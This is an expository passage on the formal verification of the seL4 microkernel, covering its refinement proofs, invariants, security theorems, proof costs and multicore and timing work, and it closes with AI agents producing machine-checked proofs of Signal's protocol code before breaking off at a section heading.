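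The model also omits physical effects, because it describes registers and logic, not voltages. Two runs can match in every modelled cycle and still differ in power use, heat or radio emissions. If a chip lowers its clock speed when it draws too much power, a difference in power use can change how long a program takes, although the number of cycles stays the same.

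## The invariants of the seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. It controls which program runs next and which memory each program can use, so a single bug in it can endanger the whole machine. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small kernel, finished proving that its C code does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) write in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

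The circuits in the earlier sections had a fixed set of registers. A kernel creates and deletes its own data structures while it runs, so its invariants have to cover objects that don't exist yet. In the 2009 proof, which used no model checkers, people worked out the invariants and a program checked every step of the argument.

### Microkernels and capabilities

Most kernels contain device drivers, file systems and network code. A microkernel leaves these to ordinary programs and keeps only what it needs to separate programs and let them communicate. seL4 provides threads, address spaces (the memory that each program sees), messages between programs and access control. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, in which programmers write machine instructions directly.

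Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that reducing a kernel to its essentials leaves parts that depend heavily on one another, so a small kernel is not necessarily simple.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to an object in the kernel and specifies what its holder may do with that object. Programs can't forge capabilities, because the kernel keeps them in tables that programs can't write to directly. Five of the six system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the kernel, require a capability. The sixth only gives up the processor.

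Capabilities also control free memory. A program with an "untyped" capability to a region of free memory can ask the kernel to "retype" part of the region, turning it into an object such as a thread control block, the kernel's record of a thread. The kernel gives the program a capability to the new object and records in a "capability derivation tree" that this capability came from the untyped one. If the program divides the region into smaller ones, the kernel records their capabilities in the tree in the same way.

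### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. They differ, for example, in how they describe the choice of which thread to run next.

| Description | How it chooses the next thread | Size in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
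| Executable specification | A search through one queue per priority, starting with the highest | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
| C implementation | The same search, using pointers and packed bit fields | 8,700 lines of C |

Isabelle/HOL is an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs people write in it. The developers produced the executable specification by writing a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language, and translating it automatically into Isabelle. A mistake in this translation couldn't invalidate the theorem, because the Haskell program is not part of the proof. The translation of the C code was more critical, so the developers modelled the meaning of C in detail, down to how each type of value is stored as bytes in memory.

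Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. If they can express a property as a condition before and after each operation, proving it for the abstract specification therefore proves it for the C code.

The original proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein and colleagues later extended it to the machine code by comparing the compiler's output with the C code, one function at a time, rather than verifying the compiler itself. An automatic tool uses a formal model of the processor's instructions to work out what each compiled function does, and SMT solvers then check that the C code allows all of that behavior.

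The comparison uses invariants from the earlier proof because kernel code, by design, breaks some rules of the C standard, which guarantees nothing about such code. With moderate compiler optimisation, the tool succeeded on every function that the original proof had covered. With the stronger optimisation that seL4 normally uses, it had succeeded on 214 of 266 functions by 2014.

The seL4 team had also tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. At first the resulting kernel crashed, because the step that links the compiled pieces relied on behaviour of the team's usual compiler that the C standard does not guarantee.

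### Forward simulation

A refinement proof has to cover runs of any length, but forward simulation let the developers compare only single steps. This method uses a relation R between abstract states and the more detailed "concrete" states. For example, R matches the derivation tree in the abstract specification with the linked list that represents it in the executable specification.

Suppose that R holds between an abstract state a and a concrete state c. For every concrete step from c to c', the abstract system must have a matching step to some state a' so that R holds again:

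R(a, c) ∧ (c → c') ⇒ there is an a' with (a → a') ∧ R(a', c')

If the initial states also match, the abstract system can match every concrete run, by induction on the number of steps. R is therefore much like an inductive invariant of the two systems running side by side. The two copies of a processor in the previous section were similar, except that here we can choose the abstract step to fit the concrete one.

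Like consecution, this condition is often too strong when it has to cover unreachable states. Suppose one of the priority queues contains an address where there is no thread. The executable specification would treat whatever is at that address as a thread, and the abstract specification has no matching step. The kernel never reaches this state, but the condition above still covers it if R doesn't describe the queues.

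The developers therefore proved invariants for each description separately and assumed them in the simulation. If A is the invariant of the abstract system and C that of the concrete one, the condition becomes:

A(a) ∧ C(c) ∧ R(a, c) ∧ (c → c') ⇒ there is an a' with (a → a') ∧ R(a', c')

This is enough because A and C hold in every reachable state. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, about 75 for the abstract specification and 80 for the executable one. They needed none for the C code in 2009, because its proof could use facts from the levels above.

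### Four kinds of invariant

Some invariants concern the layout of memory. There is no object at address 0, every object's address is a multiple of its size, and no two objects overlap. *InvariantsPre AI*, a file from the proof, gives the formal version of the last of these. If there are objects of 2^m and 2^n bytes at two different addresses x and y, then:

{x, …, x + 2^m − 1} ∩ {y, …, y + 2^n − 1} = ∅

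Typing invariants require every object to have a definite type and every reference to lead to an object of the right type. For example, a capability to a thread must contain the address of an actual thread control block. Many programming languages enforce similar rules, but seL4's are stricter and often exclude values such as 0 and −1, which the C code uses to report success or failure. Isabelle could prove automatically that much of the code preserves these invariants. The proof was difficult for only two operations, removing objects and retyping memory, and many of the other invariants exist mainly because of those two.

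Data structure invariants describe lists and similar arrangements. In a doubly linked list, if one entry points forward to another, the second must point back to the first. Code that inserts an entry has to change one pointer before the other, so the invariant is briefly false. In the model, one kernel transition is a complete operation such as a system call, so the invariant only has to hold again when the operation ends. The proof still has to cover the states in between.

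Algorithmic invariants are specific to how seL4 works. They were the most complex and took the most effort. A simple one is that only the idle thread is in the idle state. Another is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. This connects a capability in one part of memory with the state of a thread in another. Some of these invariants show that the kernel can safely skip a check because its result would always be the same.

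One algorithmic invariant is a general symmetry rule for references. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects. For example, a thread waiting for a message records its endpoint, the kernel object that messages pass through, and the endpoint's queue leads back to the thread.

Most of these invariants depend on each other, like the three clauses for the token ring. Proving one usually requires assuming others, so together they amount to one large inductive invariant.

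### Reusing memory safely

Before the kernel retypes a region of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to the objects that were there. Suppose a program creates a thread in a region of untyped memory, and the thread waits at an endpoint outside that region. The endpoint's queue then contains the thread's address. If the kernel turned the thread's memory into an ordinary page, the program could write anything there. The next message to the endpoint would make the kernel treat those bytes as a thread.

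seL4 checks for leftover references to a region of memory by looking at whether the region's untyped capability has any children in the derivation tree, because searching all of memory would be slow. The tree is stored as a list in which a capability's descendants come directly after it, so the kernel only has to look at the next entry.

The typing invariant alone does not justify such a local test. Consider a state in which the untyped capability has no children, although the thread is still in its region and the endpoint's queue still points to it. Every reference leads to an object of the right type, so the typing invariant holds. After the kernel retypes the region, the queue's pointer leads to an object of the wrong type. This state is a counterexample to induction. Klein and colleagues exclude it with three invariants about capabilities:

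1. If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere in memory.
2. If an untyped capability covers part of another capability's region, then it is a descendant of the other capability.
3. If a capability refers to an object in the region of an untyped capability, then it is a descendant of the untyped capability.

Suppose an untyped capability has no children, and therefore no descendants. The third invariant implies that no capability refers to any object in its region. The second implies that no other untyped capability covers only part of the region, so no program can be using one to create objects there. The first then implies that no object in the region is live, because a live object would have a capability referring to it.

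If an object outside the region, such as the endpoint, referred to an object inside it, then by the rule of symmetry the object inside would contain a reference back, which would make it live. There is therefore no such reference, and the kernel can safely retype the region.

In the example, the waiting thread is live, so a capability to it exists and is a descendant of the untyped capability. The kernel finds this descendant and does not allow the memory to be reused. The program must first delete the thread. The delete operation follows the thread's reference to the endpoint and removes the thread from the queue.

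Klein and colleagues call this a simplified account. In the real kernel, some references, such as those in page tables on Arm processors, may temporarily point to no valid object, as long as the proof shows that the kernel never follows them. The proof must also show that deletion and retyping preserve all the invariants used in the argument.

### The effort of the original proof

The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4.

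| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| General tools, libraries and formal models of languages | 9 |
| Abstract specification to executable specification, including invariants | 8 |
| Executable specification to C | 3 |

Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. The finished proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives a total of 1.3 million.

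About 80% of the effort in the first refinement went into invariants, and the rest into showing that the two specifications correspond. The invariants, about 155 in total, took more than six person-years, or roughly two weeks each. A UCLA project in the 1970s, which completed about a fifth of its proofs for another kernel, also found that invariants took most of the work.

Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years with the same methods, including design. They compared this favourably with conventional security certification, for which they used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the same research group, gives the rule as $1,000 per line, so the comparison is not very reliable.

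The work also uncovered many bugs. The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them related to bugs. Some were side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation. In the C code, testing and early use had revealed 16 defects before the verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is active, but one part of the code checked for 0.

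People had to find these invariants, whereas IC3 finds its own. When a proof gets stuck in an interactive prover, a person has to understand why and think of the missing fact.

In return, the developers could use a much richer language. One line is enough to state that no two objects overlap, and it stays the same length however much memory the machine has. The same invariant written as clauses over individual bits would have to grow with the memory, and a gigabyte has more than eight billion bits.

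### Programs that may do anything

The theorem also has to cover the programs that run on the kernel, which nobody can know in advance. Klein and colleagues therefore model a program's step as an arbitrary change to any memory or registers it can access, and they let a program call the kernel at any time with any arguments. The proof covers all programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", because the transition relation includes everything they could do.

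If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do and however long they run. The same is true for programs that an AI agent writes or controls.

This model lets programs do more than real ones can. In the original version, a program could change any memory accessible to programs, even another program's memory. That version was enough to prove the kernel correct, but not to prove that private information can't leak from one program to another. For the later security proofs, Klein and colleagues restricted each program to the memory that the kernel had made available to it.

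Functional correctness limits what the kernel does, but doesn't determine which programs should have access to what. If an administrator gives a program the capability to overwrite important data, the kernel will correctly let it do so. Showing that seL4 can keep programs apart required separate security theorems.

### Integrity

Integrity means that a program can't change anything without authority to do so. To make this precise, Klein and colleagues describe the intended authority in a policy. They give each thread and its memory a label, and the policy lists the rights each label has over others. These include Read, Write and Receive, as well as Grant, which lets a program pass on capabilities, and Control, which gives it complete control over another program. A single label can cover thousands of kernel objects. A state conforms to the policy if no program has more authority in it than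 the policy allows.

"seL4 Enforces Integrity" proves two theorems. The first, authority confinement, is that if a state conforms to the access-control policy, so does every state that can directly follow it, as is required for conformity to be an inductive invariant. The second, integrity, is that a step from a conforming state changes only what the policy allows the running program to change.

The integrity theorem alone covers only one step, and a program might use that step to gain more authority for later ones. Authority confinement rules this out, so the theorem applies again to the next step and every step after it.

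Suppose one thread can send messages to an endpoint where another is waiting to receive them. When the first thread sends a message, the kernel changes the second thread's status from blocked to running. The policy has to allow this change because it is an effect of sending, even though the first thread has no capability to the second. The policy doesn't allow the first thread to change the second thread's private memory, so that memory stays the same whatever code the first thread runs.

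The theorems hold only for policies in which the running program doesn't have Control over another label and no label has Grant over another, because programs could otherwise pass on authority that the policy doesn't include. Trusted programs can have more authority, but someone has to verify separately that they don't misuse it.

The system must also start in a state that conforms to the policy. Klein and colleagues developed a program that sets up the system from a written description of its objects and capabilities. They proved that its design either produces the described state or halts, but in 2014 they had not yet proved that its C code followed the design.

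The proofs of authority confinement and integrity took only 7.4 person-months. They apply to the abstract specification, and refinement extends the results to the C code.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything it has no authority to read. This is harder to define because reading leaves no visible trace, so the definition compares two runs, as in the timing proofs for BOOM.

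Klein and colleagues divide the system into partitions and derive from the policy which partitions may send information to which. To check what information can reach a partition P in one step, they take two states that look the same to P. If the running partition may send information to P, the states must also look the same to the running partition. Everything else may differ. After one step from each, the resulting states must still look the same to P.

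The original abstract specification could not satisfy this condition, because it left some choices open. Suppose a specification lets the kernel write either 0 or 1 to a variable that P can read. An implementation could choose the value according to another partition's secret and still be a valid refinement, because the specification allows both values. Klein and colleagues therefore made a version of the specification that removed every open choice whose result programs could see.

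They also had to change the scheduler so that it runs partitions on a fixed timetable, regardless of what the partitions are doing. The work on confidentiality took about 41 person-months, half of it for the confidentiality proof itself. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, finished the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

The 2014 theorem also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so device drivers have to check repeatedly whether their devices need attention. No partition can be allowed to destroy anything it shares with another, because the other partition could detect the change.

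The theorem doesn't cover timing. The kernel models contain no clock and almost nothing about caches, so one program might still learn something about another by timing its own memory accesses. The BOOM proofs covered timing in every modelled cycle but didn't cover the operating system.

### Current assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take for granted:

- The assembly code is correct. Arm versions have about 340 lines of it, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
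- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent address translations.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is running. The developers proved the conditions they thought this required, but Isabelle didn't force them to find every condition.
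- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers know that this is false, so the result applies only to the channels in the model.

The proof shows that the kernel's steps preserve the invariants, but it assumes the base case of the induction, which is that the unverified boot code makes the invariants true at the start.

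A proof about the machine code removes the compiler and linker from the list, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* includes such a proof for only one version, which runs on a 32-bit Arm processor. The version for 64-bit Intel processors has a proof of functional correctness but none of the security proofs. None of the verified versions covers the hardware that can restrict which memory a device may access, so a driver for a device with direct access to memory needs its own verification.

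Hardware doesn't always match the model. On one development board, Klein and colleagues often saw interrupts that the kernel had switched off, which are impossible in the model. They note that the model could include this fault, so that a proof could cover the kernel's response to it.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in the boot code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers.

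## How kernel design, change and concurrency affect the proof

The seL4 proof has to show that every kernel operation preserves every invariant. With m operations and p invariants, there are m × p combinations to cover. Most are easy, because most operations don't change the data that a given invariant describes. The effort the proof takes therefore depends heavily on how many operations do change that data, and the developers designed the kernel to keep that number small.

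### Restricting what kernel code can touch

Invariants take a lot of work to prove when they concern data that the whole kernel can reach. If the scheduler keeps its queues as linked lists, someone has to prove that no pointer operation in the kernel damages them. Klein and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a page table that also records which pages are on disk, which are shared copies and which still need filling with zeros. Each use would add an invariant, and every operation on the table would have to preserve them all. seL4's top-level global state consists of only five arrays, two integers and four pointers. The kernel reaches everything else through capabilities or page tables that belong to a thread.

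Most system calls run in two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything. It then carries out the operation, which can no longer fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. The checks make up a substantial fraction of the kernel, and Isabelle can prove much of what is needed about them automatically because they don't change the state.

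The kernel also leaves decisions about free memory to programs, so the developers had to prove that retyping works, but not that those programs' allocation policies are sensible. Most system calls allocate no memory, so they can't fail by running out of it. Users still have to trust the program that hands out memory, but someone can verify that program separately.

Device drivers, except the timer driver, also run as ordinary programs. Gernot Heiser argues in *Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026) that this makes the drivers easier to verify, because the kernel enforces the boundaries between components. An Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

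The developers also restricted themselves to a subset of C. The rule with the widest effect forbids taking the address of a local variable, so the proof can assume that writing through a pointer leaves local variables unchanged. The subset excludes "goto", calls through function pointers, and "switch" cases that fall through to the next case. It also limits side effects inside expressions, because C doesn't fix the order of evaluation within them. For packed bit fields, Klein and colleagues wrote a small generator that produces both the C code and an Isabelle proof that the code is correct.

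The restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. In 2009, sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles on an optimised path that was still unverified, compared with 206 in a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code. Verifying the path revealed a few defects in rare cases, and the extra checks raised the time to 259 cycles. Later optimisation reduced it to 227. By contrast, the simplifications that the UCLA project needed for its proof in the 1970s had made its kernel about ten times slower.

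### One stack and few interruptions

Suppose a kernel operation has three steps, A, X and B, and the kernel may switch to another thread at X. A must then leave the kernel in a state that is safe for anything that might run next, and whatever runs must restore the conditions B relies on. If A has only half updated a linked list, for example, other code may use the list while its invariant is false.

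seL4 avoids such switches by using a single stack for the whole kernel. A kernel with a stack for each thread can pause one thread's system call halfway and carry on with another's, whereas seL4 leaves the kernel before it starts on a different call.

Interrupts can arrive at any moment, so the kernel runs with them switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. Von Tessin counted two such points in *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation*. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel saves its progress, returns to the boundary between kernel and program, handles the interrupt and restarts the original call, including its checks. The restart re-establishes everything the call relies on, so the C code still behaves like a sequential program.

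Destroying an object is the long operation that needs these points, because it has no fixed time limit. The kernel records its progress in the last remaining capability to the object, known as a zombie capability. If another thread tries to destroy the same object in the meantime, it continues where the first stopped.

This design makes seL4 slower to respond to interrupts. In 2014, Klein and colleagues could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimated that seL4 could guarantee about 60 microseconds if it didn't have to be verified, against 41 for QNX, a commercial kernel that allows interruptions throughout. They accepted the slower response because reaching 60 would have required more interruption points in complex operations, with extra invariants that they expected to be hard and laborious to prove.

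### The cost of changing a verified kernel

A change to the kernel can invalidate parts of the proof, which the developers then have to repair. Klein and colleagues report that the effort required varies widely with the kind of change.

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day of programming | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches existing calls | one day of design and programming | under a week |
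| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The batching call runs a short, fixed sequence of existing system calls as one. If each call in the sequence preserves the invariants, the whole sequence does too, so the batching call needs little new proof.

Adding interrupts and address spaces required only minor adjustments to the existing invariants. But it introduced many new ones, and the developers had to prove that the whole kernel, including the old code, preserves them. The work took about 32% of the time they had already spent on verification.

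Adding reply capabilities changed much less code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. A reply capability lets a program that receives a request answer the sender once. The kernel creates it while delivering the message and deletes it immediately after use. Creating or deleting a capability is safe only when many conditions hold, and the kernel had previously done so only in carefully controlled places. Once it also did so during message passing, the developers had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code.

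Some of the conditions turned out to be false on those paths. The developers had to find special-case proofs or alter existing invariants, and they had to re-prove each altered invariant for the whole kernel. The change took 17% of the original proof effort. Relative to the share of code involved, this was at least five times as much effort as adding interrupts and address spaces, although the two sets of percentages are measured against slightly different totals.

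These are single examples from one project, and Klein and colleagues say they can't quantify how much work a change takes in general. The invariants also sometimes saved work. In one case, knowing what was always true let a programmer reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### Making every system call finite

Hyperkernel, which University of Washington researchers presented in 2017, takes restrictions like seL4's much further so that an SMT solver can do most of the proof. Its developers started from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, and redesigned the interface so that every system call finishes within a fixed number of steps.

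For example, when a Unix program duplicates a file descriptor (a number referring to an open file), the kernel searches for the lowest free number. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free. This moves the search from the kernel into the program, much as seL4 moved its allocation policy out of the kernel.

A system call without unbounded loops has a limited number of paths, so a tool can translate all of them into a formula. The solver can then search for counterexamples to induction, as in hardware model checking, and for steps that violate the specification. The developers checked 50 system calls and other handlers with the Z3 solver in about 15 minutes, but they still had to write the specification and the invariants by hand.

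The finite interface also makes the difficulty of the proof depend less on the number of state variables. If a call reads and writes only a few entries in a table, the formula for its code doesn't get longer when the table gets larger.

In return, programs have to do more work. An operation such as destroying a large object can take any number of steps, so Hyperkernel makes programs release the object's resources in many small calls. Hyperkernel also runs on only one processor core, so its proof avoids the problems of concurrency.

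### Several processor cores

seL4's existing proofs also apply only to a kernel on a single core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, explains what changes when there are more. A program on one core can alter memory while the kernel runs on another, so someone has to prove that the kernel doesn't depend on anything that programs can alter. Two cores may also run kernel code at the same time, and each could then see the other's half-finished updates. The original proof treats a whole kernel call as one transition, so it doesn't cover those intermediate states.

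Lewis says existing methods for verifying concurrent code work for small or self-contained algorithms, but seL4 is neither small in that sense nor modular. The project also wants to reuse as much of its existing proof as possible.

The simplest way to keep cores from interfering with each other is to put one lock around the whole kernel, so that only one core can run kernel code at a time. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney presented measurements showing that this lock added around 50% overhead to critical operations. seL4's calls are so short that even a little locking work slows them noticeably.

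The alternative is a static multikernel, which von Tessin had proposed earlier. Each core runs its own copy of seL4, and the copies share no memory or data structures. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and interrupts. Since no kernel can read another's half-finished updates, much of the single-core proof should apply to each copy.

The developers must still prove that the copies stay separate. In Lewis's plan, they first verify the changed code as if it ran alone, then list the conditions for separation and prove that the kernel maintains them. Next they generalise the specification to several copies at different memory locations, and they introduce full concurrency last. The code changes had passed the first step by 2024. Proofcraft presented further work in April 2026, but the proofs are not finished.

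Separation also has to hold when the kernels start. Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality pointed out at the seL4 Summit that the memory map a computer's firmware provides doesn't contain enough information to divide resources between the kernels. Some other program, outside the verified code, has to divide them before the kernels boot.

CertiKOS, a project at Yale University, showed that a kernel shared by several cores can have a complete correctness proof. In 2016 its developers presented a concurrent kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly code, which they had verified in the theorem prover Coq. Separate locks protect different data structures, so several cores can run kernel code at once.

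The CertiKOS developers built the kernel and its proof in layers. Suppose several cores share a queue that has its own lock. A low layer contains the proof that only one core can hold the lock at a time. In the layer above, an operation on the queue can count as a single step, because no other core can see it half finished. Code in higher layers relies only on the queue's specification and doesn't mention the lock.

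The developers proved that each function follows its specification whatever the other cores and threads do, and in whatever valid order they do it. This lets them verify functions one at a time and combine the results. The kernel is somewhat smaller than the original seL4, but concurrency would normally make the proof harder. The layers allow each part of the proof to leave out most of the kernel's code, which is difficult to arrange in seL4 because its functions depend heavily on one another.

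### New features in 2026

In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the first functional-correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality version, on RISC-V processors. This version can limit how much processor time a program uses. In an example from Heiser, an Ethernet driver is limited to 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can interrupt an important control loop without taking too much of the loop's time.

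Proofcraft describes this as the largest new feature in seL4, with wide-ranging changes to the kernel's code and interface. The proof took years to complete, and Proofcraft now has to port it to 64-bit Arm processors. In an article written a few months earlier, Heiser had expected the verification to finish in 2027.

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) followed in August. On this architecture, the kernel manages virtual processors for guest operating systems and the floating-point state of each thread, neither of which the security proofs had covered before. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where values can remain after it switches to another program. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explained at the seL4 Summit that this required new proof techniques.

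Proofcraft also relaxed the fixed timetable that the confidentiality proof had required. Developers can now load several timetables, for example one with long time slices while virtual machines start up and one with shorter slices afterwards. Proofcraft verified this change as well.

### Leaks through timing

Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes how the timing leaks that the confidentiality proof leaves out can arise even between programs that share no memory. When program T reads its own data, the processor may push program S's data out of a cache. S's next read is then slower than usual, which can reveal to S that T was active.

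Time protection is a set of kernel features that prevent such leaks. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches. When it switches programs, it clears the small caches and other temporary state inside the core, then waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Without the wait, the length of the switch could reveal what the previous program had done. The x86 and Arm processors that researchers tested had no instruction for clearing much of this state, but a RISC-V design called Cheshire now provides what the kernel needs.

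The first attempt to add time protection to the seL4 proof broke many existing proofs. The abstract specification kept a record of every address the kernel had touched, and the researchers had to prove that these addresses belonged to the running program's partition. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 breakages still to be repaired: about 245 in the proofs of invariants, 94 in those about access control and 346 in those about information flow.

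With such a record, even reading memory changes the state, so a proof that relied on reads changing nothing no longer works. Refinement was also a problem because the C code accesses addresses that the abstract specification doesn't mention, so a limit on the specification's addresses didn't automatically apply to the code.

The researchers replaced the record with one new invariant: references in kernel objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. They intend to use it to show that every access in the C code stays within bounds, without tracking accesses in the abstract specification. In June 2026, the proof that the abstract specification preserves the invariant was still in progress, with the refinement to C to come next. By September, replacing the record had removed the main cause of the breakages.

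Communication makes time protection harder. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T may not send anything back. When T reads the page, it can push parts of the page out of the cache. S can detect this the next time it uses the page, so T's reads have sent information to S. To close this channel, the kernel needs to clear just the affected part of the cache, which Cheshire's hardware also allows.

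### What programs can assume about the kernel

Programs that run on seL4 need proofs too, and those proofs depend on what each system call does. seL4's C code follows the abstract specification, but Sison found that nobody had proved that the specification matches the descriptions in seL4's reference manual. Researchers had verified the main loop of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming that the system calls behave as the manual describes.

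The hardest calls to verify are those that wait for another program. A program that calls Recv may have to wait until a different program calls Signal. Meanwhile, the kernel may handle any finite number of unrelated calls and interrupts. The researchers therefore have to prove facts about the call that starts the wait and the call that ends it. They also have to prove by induction that none of the steps in between, which depend on other programs, disturbs the state the waiting program relies on.

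Sison found no earlier proof of this kind for a call that waits for another program. The closest was the CertiKOS project's proof for a call that waits for input or output. The seL4 proofs are almost complete for some initial cases. Until they cover more of the interface, people who verify programs on seL4 have to supply their own descriptions of the calls. For example, Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois told the seL4 Summit that a team verifying an Ethernet driver had replaced the system calls with stand-ins with minimal specifications.

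### Code size and interaction

Citing an earlier study, Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification would quadruple the work. This seems to support size as the explanation for the effort.

This growth is what we would expect if most parts of a kernel interact. If the numbers of operations and invariants both double, there are four times as many combinations to check. Now suppose that a specification of size n splits into k equal parts that don't affect each other. The effort becomes proportional to

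k × (n/k)² = n²/k

so ten independent parts would take a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the parts also need specifications for their interfaces, and adds that a minimal microkernel has little internal modularity to exploit.

The changes to seL4 allow a closer comparison, since the kernel, the tools and most of the people stayed the same. Reply capabilities involved little code but a lot of proof work, because creating and deleting capabilities affects invariants across the kernel. In the work on time protection, two ways of stating the same security goal led to very different amounts of proof repair, although the kernel was the same.

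Size still matters, because a larger kernel usually has more parts that can interact, and there are too few verified kernels to separate the effects of size and interaction statistically. Hyperkernel and CertiKOS also differ from seL4 in their functions and tools, so their proofs alone can't show which matters more. But the evidence from seL4 suggests that interaction explains proof effort better than size does. The number of invariants a change disturbs is a better guide to the proof effort it requires than the number of lines it adds.

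## Proofs of software written by AI systems

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. In 2026, AI agents wrote far longer proofs about compiled programs in a few weeks. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected AI to make proofs easy to produce. Kleppmann argued that language models can safely make mistakes in a proof because a proof checker rejects every invalid one and the model can try again. But the checker only checks that a proof establishes a given statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement describes the right system and captures what its users want.

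### Four tasks in a safety proof

Proving a system safe by induction involves four tasks:

- Stating the property means writing down P.
- Modelling the system means writing down the initial states, Init, and the transition relation, T.
- Finding the invariant means coming up with a formula Inv.
- Checking the invariant means showing that Inv satisfies initiation and consecution and implies P.

A SAT solver checks a circuit's invariant, but checking the invariant of an operating system kernel such as seL4 requires a written proof, which a small program verifies step by step. In the theorem provers Lean and Rocq, this program is also called the kernel, although it is unrelated to operating systems.

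The check catches a wrong invariant but can miss a wrong property or model. In the extreme case, a faulty model has no initial states, and we can prove any property P of it by taking Inv to be "false", a formula that no state satisfies. Initiation and consecution then hold trivially, and "false" implies every P.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents from Google DeepMind that proved security properties of libsignal's machine code. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal messaging app.

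The proofs cover both the handshake, in which two people agree on a secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become private again after such a theft.

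Human experts decided what to prove, and an agent wrote the specification in Lean under their guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs on its own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't succeed by proving an easier statement.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specification and a formal description of how AArch64 (64-bit Arm) instructions behave. That description supplies the transition relation for the machine code itself, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

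The summary attached to DeepMind's blog announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a different length, "over three million lines". This may be an earlier count that DeepMind did not update, because *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reported DeepMind's figure as over six million on the same day.

The proofs cover only part of libsignal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents analysed a small command-line program that uses the library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. They left out key generation, where a flaw can undermine everything else. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a faulty change to Debian's version of OpenSSL that made keys guessable.

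The agents produced two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key. A computational proof shows that any attack an efficient program could carry out would almost certainly fail if the underlying cryptographic operations are as secure as people assume. The computational proofs cover only attackers without quantum computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from an attacker who has a quantum computer in the future.

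The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. To test the method, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. For each copy, the system produced a checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This shows that the specification rules out those two bugs, but not that it would rule out others.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

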